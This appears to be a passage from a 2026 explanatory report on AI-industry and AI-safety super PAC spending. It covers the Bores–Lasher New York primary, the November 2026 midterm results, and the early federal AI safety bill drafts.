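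Bores worked from 2014 to 2019 for Palantir, a data company whose customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the advertisement's narrator said, according to Wright in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. The advertisement also said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for ICE. His campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling its claims false and defamatory, but Think Big stood by them.

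The attack was misleading, though it had a real basis. By the end of his time at Palantir, Bores was leading its work with the federal government. According to Wimbish, he worked on contracts with the Justice Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs but never on the one with ICE. Bores has said he quit over the company's immigration work. A voter could still object that he stayed for five years, and Arc of Justice, a civil rights group, made that kind of objection in January. Its president did not answer when City & State (2026) asked whether he was working with a rival campaign or a super PAC.

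Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, but one of the group's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded the company. This let Bores argue that the people behind the advertisements did not care about immigrants and were really angry about something else.

### How Bores used the attack

Bores used the attack to raise money as soon as it became public. He posted that the network was going after someone with a master's degree in computer science and nearly a decade in the technology industry. He added that its backers were "telling on themselves" if they were afraid of regulators who understood their industry. Common Dreams reported that he then posted a donation link and asked supporters to stop "Trump megadonors" from writing technology policy. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, congratulated him in a statement that day on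 becoming the first target.

The attack ads also gave Bores free publicity. Bores first bought advertising on 11 May, five months after the attacks started, according to Nguyen in *AI tried to bury this politician*. By then national reporters had been covering him for half a year as the man the AI industry wanted to stop. Bores said the attack ads were making his name better known, according to West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress*.

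By 3 June Bores's campaign had raised about $3.7 million, $1 million more than Lasher's but less than Schlossberg's $3.9 million or Conway's $6.6 million. Neither Schlossberg nor Conway faced a hostile industry. Employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had given Bores at least $357,000, more than half of it from Anthropic's staff, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The attack may have helped him raise money, but the totals can be explained without it.

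In June, progressive groups and unions with no connection to Anthropic also began campaigning for Bores. Their new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, spent $250,000 on two videos accusing "AI oligarchs" of trying to buy the seat. Adam Green, who co-founded its sister organisation, told Wimbish the aim was "to turn their volume from an asset to a liability." He considered Anthropic a poor messenger for this argument because it is itself a large AI company.

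Lasher exploited the same weakness at a debate on 4 June. According to Fortune (2026), he accused Bores of telling voters about the company spending millions to defeat him but not about Anthropic and a crypto billionaire, who were spending to elect him. The billionaire was Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic. Bores had wanted voters to ask who was paying for the advertisements, but by June the answer was embarrassing for him too. On the day of the primary, The Verge asked whether any corporate money, even from the supposedly good side of AI, had become a liability. It also reported that, according to the campaign, Bores had never planned to make AI safety central to his run.

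### The money on each side

Leading the Future was almost the only group spending on the race at first, but Bores's supporters had overtaken it in spending by early June. The figures below come from City & State for January, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* for March, City & State (2026) for April, Transformer's tracker for early June, and Brown and colleagues for 17 June.

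| Spending to date | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $0.4 million | none reported |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million |
| April | $2.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | more than $10 million |
| Whole campaign | about $8.2 million | $13 million to $19 million |

The final counts all put spending against Bores at about $8 million. They differ on spending for him because they include different groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million for the two networks together. Subtracting Citation Needed's count of $8.2 million spent against Bores leaves $13.1 million spent by Public First, which agrees with the $13 million in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

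Stan puts spending at more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him, and attributes all of the $15 million to Public First. About $2 million of that may instead have come from super PACs outside the Public First network. One of them, You Can Push Back, had spent $1.9 million by early June, which would account for almost all of the $2 million.

The highest totals openly include such groups. *Micah takes Manhattan* (City & State, 2026) cites Politico's tally of about $18 million for Bores, which includes a super PAC that Larsen funded. Public First's $13.1 million, Larsen's $3.5 million pledge and the $0.6 million that the super PAC Dream NYC had spent by early June add up to about $17.2 million. Rogelberg counts $19 million for all the super PACs on the safety side, which brings the total AI money to $27 million. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public,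 2026), published the day before the vote, gives $15 million for both sides combined, which looks like an older count.

The right figure for comparing the two networks is $21.3 million, which was 42 percent of their combined spending on congressional primaries that year. Roughly $27 million is a better figure for the total that voters saw from AI interests.

Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also put $10 million into a super PAC supporting Lasher, who used to work for him. Campbell and Wuthmann counted more than $39 million in total outside spending, or over $360 for each of the 107,890 votes cast. Without Bloomberg's $10 million, the total is about $29 million, the same as WYSU's figure for AI and technology groups on both sides.

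### The polls and the result

Most of the published polls came from people with a stake in the race. At the end of February, Leading the Future's poll put Bores at 11 percent, while Public First's put him in the lead with 20 percent. Transformer obtained both polls and noted that each side believed its own advertising was working. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) describes a poll for Conway's campaign that also put Bores at 11 percent, and Conway had no obvious reason to favour either network. Emerson College Polling's survey for the television station PIX11 is the only poll in the table that a news organisation paid for.

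| Poll dates | Who paid | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 February | Leading the Future | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| 26–27 February | Public First | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
| 25 February – 2 March | Conway's campaign | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| 9–13 March | Bores's campaign | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 | 31 |
| 16–17 May | PIX11 | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 32 |
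| Result, 23 June | | 34.9 | 38.9 | 10.9 | 6.1 | |

Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes, 41,940 to 37,637. Nina Schwalbe, whom few voters knew until late in the race, came fourth with 7 percent.

In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He also promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores, according to Rogelberg. Axios reported that he supports a moratorium on building data centres, a position the industry is unlikely to have welcomed.

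### Whether the money beat him

The race was close enough for the advertisements to have decided it. They changed the result if they persuaded 2,152 people, or 2 percent of those who voted, to vote for Lasher instead of Bores. If they only moved people from Bores to minor candidates, they would have needed to move twice as many. Research on campaigns suggests that advertising has more effect in primaries than in general elections, so a shift of that size is quite possible. NOTUS called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election, and a Common Dreams columnist who opposes the network feared that its approach "may be working".

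Bores had at least $13 million on his side, against $8 million spent attacking him. Counting Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher as well would bring the outside money hurting Bores to about $18 million, which is within the range that broader counts give for his supporters' spending. Anyone who thinks money decided the race has to explain why the advertisements against Bores had more effect than the ones for him.

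Timing is one possible explanation, since first impressions may last. By early March, when many voters were hearing of Bores for the first time, Think Big had spent nearly $2 million and Public First less than a third as much. But experiments on campaign contact have generally found that early persuasion fades before people vote, and Bores's standing didn't fall while he was being outspent.

Hart Research conducted two polls, which are easier to compare than polls from different firms. Between mid-March and early May, Bores rose from 19 to 21 percent and Lasher from 14 to 20. The attack may have held Bores back while Lasher gained, or Bloomberg's advertisements may have helped Lasher. Bloomberg's super PAC had spent $4.3 million by April, far more than anyone had then spent for or against Bores.

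When Axios asked Vlasto about Bores's defeat, he said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, took this as a sign that the network knew it wasn't responsible. Encode AI campaigns for AI safety rules, so Calvin had an interest in saying this. Vlasto may instead have held back because boasting would have reminded voters elsewhere who was paying for the advertisements. Still, a group that wants politicians to fear it loses some of that effect by staying quiet, and Fairshake had been quick to claim credit after 2024.

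### Whether the attack helped him

Calvin also told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." He is right about the margin, but the earlier polling is harder to confirm. The earliest poll of the main candidates seems to be from the beginning of February. It had Bores at 9 percent, but the network had been attacking him for more than two months by then, so on Calvin's account the poll should already have reflected some of the backlash.

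Bores's rise is also less remarkable next to Lasher's. Leaving out undecided voters makes the February polls easier to compare with the result. On that basis, Leading the Future's poll had Bores at 17 percent and Lasher at 9, so by June Bores had gained 18 points and Lasher 30. Public First's poll had them at 29 and 27 percent, which makes the gains 6 and 12 points. Lasher gained more whichever poll is right, and no industry had attacked him. Schlossberg's support had collapsed in the meantime, and many of his former supporters needed another candidate.

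Prediction markets fit the backlash argument somewhat better. Bettors had Lasher well ahead in March, when he was still at or below 19 percent in the polls, but by June they gave Bores a 41 percent chance, according to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*. They evidently thought Bores's position had improved in the spring. Sympathy for a man under attack could explain the change, but Public First also increased its spending on him more than tenfold during those months.

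The attack probably brought in much of that money. Public First wanted to show that politicians who backed safety rules would not stand alone, so it could hardly leave the industry's first target undefended. The attack helped Bores in this sense by making his race a matter of prestige for people with $13 million to spend. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that they also wanted to say they had elected a champion of AI regulation. If so, they might have supported him anyway, though surely with less money.

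Polling gives only modest support to the idea that voters rallied to Bores over AI. In a national survey by Blue Rose Research, cited by Rogelberg, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Some voters probably chose Bores because billionaires were attacking him, whether or not they cared about AI, but none of the polls shows how many.

### Local explanations

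Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler, his former boss, endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul, for whom he had also worked, and the city comptroller, Mark Levine, supported him too. His high early odds in the prediction markets suggest that people who followed New York politics expected this support to matter.

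Nadler's endorsement had no obvious effect at first. In Leading the Future's polling, Lasher fell from 8 percent in early February to 6 percent late that month. He rose later, after Bloomberg's super PAC paid for advertisements about him. The endorsements and the advertisements probably worked together, since many voters would have learned from an advertisement that their retiring congressman wanted Lasher to succeed him.

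Age also mattered. Lasher led Bores by 32 percent to 21 among likely voters aged 50 and over in a June poll that Siena College conducted for AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans. A few weeks earlier, he had led by only two points among likely voters of all ages. According to AARP, the older voters cared most about Social Security and the cost of living. A long-serving Democratic insider could expect to do well on those issues, and older people vote in primaries at high rates.

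Bores also had local support. Carolyn Maloney, who represented the Upper East Side in Congress until new district boundaries forced her to run against Nadler in 2022, endorsed him, according to Fortune (2026). His Assembly seat is on the East Side. Yet Lasher won many precincts there that observers had expected Bores to carry, and easily won the Upper West Side. The race would have been much closer if Bores had won the neighbourhoods where he was best known.

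That loss may have happened because the advertisements about ICE damaged Bores among older liberals on the East Side, or because those voters trusted Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg more than they trusted Maloney. In the Emerson College poll, women preferred Lasher by 24 percent to 15, and men preferred Bores by 27 to 19. A split of that size is hard to attribute to the money, because both sexes saw the same television advertisements. Campaigns can, however, aim online advertisements at particular groups.

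On balance, the local explanation accounts for the most with the fewest assumptions. It explains why bettors favoured Lasher before most of the AI money arrived and why he gained more than Bores did. The attack may still have lost Bores the last two points, though the money it attracted may have gained him more than that.

### What other officials could learn from it

Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter other state legislators and members of Congress from trying to regulate AI, according to Brown and colleagues. On election night he said that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example". Shortly before the vote he had been more hopeful, telling NOTUS, in *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*, that he wanted people to learn that advocating strong regulation despite all that money "is the winning electoral strategy." Both statements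 helped his campaign. The forum post asking people to support him likewise said the network wanted every other politician to see him destroyed. These are claims about what the spenders intended, and none comes from an official who had changed course.

Bores's defeat alone is weak evidence that the attack hurt him. Suppose he began as one of four serious candidates with equal chances, and an official thinks it equally likely that the attack did nothing or that it cut his chance of winning from 25 percent to 5 percent. Bores would lose 75 percent of the time in the first case and 95 percent in the second, so his defeat should raise the official's estimate of the probability that the attack hurt him from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75), or about 56 percent. The narrow margin might well bring that estimate back down. But few officials reason this way, and it is easier to remember that Bores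 wrote the AI law and then lost than to remember a table of polls.

Lasher, who won, had backed the same bill as Bores in the same chamber and was running for the same seat, but the networks largely ignored him. An official could conclude that voting for AI safety rules, or co-sponsoring them alongside many others, is fairly safe, but that writing the bill and building a reputation on it can bring an $8 million attack. That would deter officials from leading on such bills rather than from voting for them, so the effect would hardly show in roll-call votes.

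The comparison is imperfect because Leading the Future had a tactical reason to spare Lasher. He was the strongest rival to Bores, its main target, and attacking both would have wasted money. A co-sponsor in another race might therefore still be attacked. But the decision to spare Lasher does show that the network cared more about defeating Bores than about who won the seat, since a group seeking a friendlier vote on AI from the district would have had to support a candidate other than Bores or Lasher.

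Other officials also saw what Bores went through during the months of attacks. He had to answer charges about ICE from January to June, in a city where immigration raids had caused outrage, and then defend himself against the charge that the people who came to his aid were buying him. The vote count doesn't reflect this strain, which would have been much the same if he had won by four points instead of losing by four.

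Another legislator could not count on as much help. Public First's $13 million for Bores was about four fifths of the $16.6 million its super PACs had spent on all congressional races by mid-July. The attack on Bores accounted for only about a third of Leading the Future's spending. Leading the Future could have afforded similarly expensive attacks on two or three more legislators who had written safety bills, and Public First would have struggled to defend them all. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that it was "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon."

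## Backlash and the November 2026 elections

Apart from its campaign against Alex Bores, Leading the Future used its spending on 2026 congressional races to support candidates it liked, and until the summer nearly all of them won. In November its candidates lost almost every close race, and by then its second-largest funder had stopped giving. Supporters of AI safety rules called this a backlash against the industry's money. But Democrats also gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the group's losing candidates were Republicans who might well have lost even without its support.

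### The primary record

The network's first results came in early March, when three Republicans it had supported with $500,000 or more each won their primaries, two in Texas and one in North Carolina. According to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), the seats were so Republican that these victories "all but" guaranteed three new friendly members of Congress. In Illinois, the network spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean beat several Democrats to her left. Zac Moffatt told Fox News that this success had let the network expand into more races.

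By early July the network had backed 28 candidates, by CNBC's count. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. But Public First had almost the same record, since every candidate it supported except Bores had won.

Two rival networks can both win nearly all the time if they mostly back favourites and avoid opposing each other. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. A win rate also gives a small sum spent on a safe incumbent the same weight as a large sum spent on a close race. In *Election results*, White examined primary spending by crypto and AI super PACs in 88 seats. The super PACs achieved their aim in 80, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their dollars went to the winning side.

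Winning a primary also doesn't guarantee winning the seat. The North Carolina Republican, Laurie Buckhout, lost in November.

### Fairshake's 92 percent

The crypto network Fairshake offers a clearer example because its claims are on record and the races have ratings. A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) divides the races into two groups by how likely Fairshake's candidate was to win. The groups total 92 races, one fewer than Fairshake's count.

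| Type of race | Won | Entered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Both | 84 | 92 | 91% |

Fairshake's headline win rate mostly reflects how many favourites it chose to support. If its money had no effect and each of the 18 competitive races was a coin toss, Fairshake could expect to win 9 of them and all 74 of the other races, or 83 of 92 (90 percent). It actually won 84. Even if it had lost every competitive race, its rate would have been 80 percent.

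The record looks worse when measured by dollars spent. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. It won only one of its four competitive general elections, the Senate race in Nebraska. The industry's largest loss was in Ohio, where it spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

Several of the crypto industry's attacks in primaries also failed. Crypto super PACs spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in an Illinois House race and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in Florida. All three won their primaries and then their seats. The industry did better in competitive primaries as a whole, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million it spent backed winners.

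An official deciding whether to oppose an industry would learn more from these attacks than from 74 safe victories. Brown's 2024 defeat had been the best-known warning of what crypto money could do, and White argues that legislators now have much less reason to fear that money. Both election results call for caution, though, because Trump's large margin in Ohio could explain Brown's loss in 2024 and a strong Democratic year could explain his win in 2026.

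### The donors step back

After Bores's defeat in June, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico anonymously that the network was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale (*Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*). The network's later behaviour fits this account, as it did not spend against Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate in San Francisco who wrote both of California's frontier AI safety bills.

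Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the network might have done better to back Bores, who, unlike Micah Lasher, did not support a moratorium on data centres.

The network also never received $25 million it had counted on. It had said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and in February it told the New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. He wrote that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here."

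Employees had criticised Brockman's donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post for staff on 1 June. The post, which OpenAI published ten days before Brockman's message, said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

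In July, seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to the rival super PAC Guardrails Alliance (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). That is less than 1 percent of the donation Brockman withheld. The employees' objections probably mattered much more than their money, because an AI company depends on people who can easily find work at a competitor.

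Several groups claimed credit for the change. Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused Brockman's reversal. Brad Carson of Public First told Politico that pressure from his super PACs had made OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future. Brockman's message best supports the explanation that he changed course because of staff, since the only problem he mentions is the effect on people at the company.

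The public did not learn of his decision until 30 September, so for more than three months an official estimating the network's budget could have included $25 million that its donor had no plans to give. The unpaid gift may also explain part of the gap between the total the network announced in April and the money its lead committee had received.

In October, the lead committee reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Jay Carney, who works for the investor Ron Conway, said that Conway regretted giving to the network. Conway's gift had been small, but he was the network's best-known Democratic donor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

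### Into the safe seats

The AI super PACs mostly avoided the races that would decide control of Congress. Sledge reported that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by 29 October. Leading the Future and Public First had together spent $50.7 million on primaries. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated "how much the public despises the data center buildout".

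Fear of voters is a plausible explanation but not the only one. Heavy spending in a competitive seat would have antagonised one of the two parties the network works with, and its money was likely to have more effect in primaries. Chamon and Kaplan's model also predicts that a group will avoid spending in close races, but only if officials believe its threats. Leading the Future had made no new threats since Bores lost.

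Some of the network's spending was hard to connect with its purpose. Hashim and Irwin found that most of its spending in the month to mid-October, about $4.65 million, went to uncompetitive races. That included $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored a strict AI bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. The network supported Moran instead of attacking him, perhaps to buy goodwill from someone who was going to win anyway.

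Groups that favour stricter rules were raising their spending at the same time. Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, a new super PAC run by veterans of Democratic campaigns, announced $4 million in spending against Republicans.

### The results for each network

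AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the whole campaign, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, gives a lower total of $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. The industry figure is probably too low, since Hashim and Irwin had already counted $28.4 million three weeks before the election and Citation Needed's database lists $37.6 million for Leading the Future. Even if the industry side spent $37.6 million, about $41 million of the $79 million came from everyone else, so the industry's network had lost its advantage in spending.

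Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, the Democrat, who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts AI spending on her at nearly $4.1 million, starting with her primary runoff. Gage found $3.2 million in the federal filings.

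Buckhout and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, also lost after the network backed them. Gage counts Buckhout's race among three competitive general elections that the network entered and lost, but according to White's figures, the network spent its $509,000 on her primary. In the autumn, the AI money in her race came from Guardrails Alliance, which spent $612,000 against her. A fourth Republican, Jay Feely of Arizona, lost in November after the network had promised $600,000 for his primary. The network's best result outside the safe seats was Democrat Jared Moskowitz's win in Florida.

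The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of its Republicans lost. Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican in Colorado, Brian Poindexter won in Ohio, and Bob Brooks won in Pennsylvania. Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer lost in Texas, and Rhett Marques lost in Alabama even though Public First had spent $960,000 on his primary. Scott Singer, another Public First candidate, lost to Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future backed. Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska senator, was the only Republican on Gage's list to win, and Fairshake had supported him with far more money.

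The table covers the 12 candidates Gage names from the two networks, leaving out Wiener, who won a San Francisco seat that no Republican was likely to take.

| Supported by | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have correctly predicted the results for 11 of the 12 candidates. A guess based only on which network supported them, with Public First's candidates winning and Leading the Future's losing, would have been right for 7, little better than chance. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that voters punished the industry's candidates more than other Republicans.

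Tallies that combine AI and crypto money can't settle the question either. The morning after the election, White counted $74.7 million from the two industries on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The crypto industry's $64 million in Ohio accounts for about 86 percent of the losing money. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that supports AI, spent about $2 million on Senate Republicans in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas. All four lost, but the group was not part of Leading the Future.

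### A strong Democratic year

The results had major causes unrelated to AI. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) described them as a rejection of President Trump's agenda, which the war with Iran and rising costs had undermined. Democrats won Senate seats in Texas, Iowa, Kansas and South Carolina. Wealthy donors with other interests also fared badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

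The same caution applies to victories claimed by the other side. Gage reports that Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed candidates in 11 cases, and the candidate lost every time. Both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so the 11 cases involve ten people, nine of them Republicans. A group that opposes vulnerable Republicans in a Democratic landslide will have an excellent record even if its advertisements have no effect. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave.

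The exception is Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance opposed and who also lost. A national swing towards Democrats doesn't explain his defeat. One race can't establish that an attack over AI money works, but a defeat like his would worry a Democrat in a safe seat, who has more to fear from a challenger in their own party than from a Republican.

Candidates also took strong positions on AI without obvious harm to their campaigns. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on systems that improve themselves, which goes much further than any safety plan or reporting rule. Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million to help his opponent, Mike Rogers, but El-Sayed won. He might have won without mentioning AI, but a candidate in a close race who feared the industry's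 money would have been unlikely to provoke the industry in the last three weeks of the campaign.

### What voters thought

Americans were uneasy about AI well before the vote. In an NBC News poll in March, cited by Rogelberg, 57 percent of voters said its risks outweighed its benefits. Specific rules such as the RAISE Act also polled well. But a voter can favour a rule without giving it any weight when choosing a candidate, and polls on that question disagree widely:

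- In a New York Times and Siena poll in October, less than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. The subject tied for 19th place, while 22 percent named the economy.
- A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 3 percent considered AI the country's most important problem.
- In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

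The results differ mostly because the polls asked different questions. The October polls made people choose one issue, whereas voters in the exit poll could name any number of major factors. More of them named corruption, the cost of living and the war than AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. They concluded that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional elections. The center campaigns for AI safety rules, so it had an incentive to claim a stronger effect.

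Campaign spending is further evidence of what voters cared about, because campaigns had a lot to lose if they misjudged it. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In almost half of the key House races, the Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in the public notes it uses to tell friendly super PACs which messages to use. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Hashim and colleagues thought AI mattered mainly because it added to worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills.

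There is less evidence on how voters treat candidates who take AI money. The poll of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio commissioned by a rival super PAC suggested that these candidates would lose votes. Republicans lost the Senate races in all three states, but they also lost in states where AI groups had spent nothing. Few voters would have known about the money, since most of the advertisements didn't mention AI. An experiment would give stronger evidence if it revealed an advertisement's funder to a random half of voters and then compared how the two halves voted.

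Without such evidence, the case for backlash is weaker than the headlines suggest. Voters disliked AI, and some campaigns thought the industry's political spending was worth attacking, but the election results can be explained without assuming that this spending lost anyone a seat.

### Data centres are a different issue

Voters opposed the industry most clearly on data centres, voting against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of which were in Ohio. Gage reports that the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win key races.

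People oppose data centres because of electricity prices, water, noise and tax breaks. In their campaign notes, for example, the Democrats attacked Republicans for backing a bill that would give data centre developers $80 billion in tax breaks. A voter who wants to keep a data centre out of town may have no opinion on whether AI developers should publish safety plans, and stopping construction would do nothing to make a model safer. Legislators can also satisfy that voter with rules on land use or electricity, without regulating AI developers. The ballot measures are therefore good evidence that officials can defy technology companies and remain popular, but poor evidence that voters will reward a legislator for writing an AI safety bill.

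Opposition to data centres did not always win, either. In a Republican House primary in Utah in June, Karianne Lisonbee attacked Blake Moore over his position on a large proposed data centre. Moore won, Axios reported, after stressing that data centres were important to national security and asking for local communities to have a say over water.

In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) agreed that few people voted on AI alone, and noted that the winning Democrats had little consensus. Some had run against data centres, and others had accepted help from AI companies' supporters. Their victory gave the party power over AI policy, but Democrats had not agreed how to use it.

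### The network's reply

Leading the Future denied opposing safeguards. In April, advocacy groups urged several Democrats to refuse its support, citing the power of a few technology companies and threats to children and jobs. Moffatt and Josh Vlasto replied in a statement to Axios that they would support candidates committed to a national framework that "protects the safety of users, families, and communities." In July, the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions."

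After the election, the network said it had always planned to work over several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares". This is a fair point about its allies in safe seats, who may serve for decades and whose votes count as much as those of members who won close races. If the network mainly wanted access to future legislators, its spending partly succeeded.

Its allies also argued during the campaign that voters did not dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups were claiming credit for victories they had not caused. The polls on voters' most important issue support this. Kovacevich had made a similar complaint after the New York primary, telling Politico that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed." But if AI didn't decide these elections, no one lost a seat for supporting safety rules either, and officials have less reason to fear the subject.

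The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million, enough for two more attacks on the scale of the one against Bores. To do much more, it would need new money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are its only remaining large donors now that the Brockmans and Conway have left. Hashim and Irwin expect it to return in 2028 with a much more partisan plan. If it sides openly with Republicans, Democrats who write safety bills will have less reason to please it, because it will probably oppose them whatever they do.

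## What members of Congress did with AI bills in 2026

The main House bill on AI safety became stronger during 2026, although Congress passed no AI safety rules that year and the industry's super PACs are an obvious possible reason. The bill's sponsors introduced an improved version a month after Alex Bores lost his primary, and its leading Democrat set out to strengthen it again after the November elections. Many of the bill's opponents wanted tougher rules and objected because it would override state laws.

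### The White House framework and the June draft

On 20 March the White House published a framework for AI legislation that urged Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. The administration was less keen on replacing those laws with federal duties. It had been sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In early June Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

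Days later, on 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner, according to LawAI, a legal research group. His office said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the two were inviting comments before formally introducing a bill.

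The draft's safety duties resembled those in state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer would also have to explain how it protects its model weights, responds to safety incidents and manages the risk from models it uses internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

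In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026), a law firm analysis, concluded that the draft could preempt all three laws. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal safety duties.

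That exchange satisfied few of the groups that had fought the moratorium. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union both opposed the preemption clause. State lawmakers again feared losing their powers, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control over AI, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts." The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry groups also had objections, but called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action.

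### Pressure on Trahan from supporters of regulation

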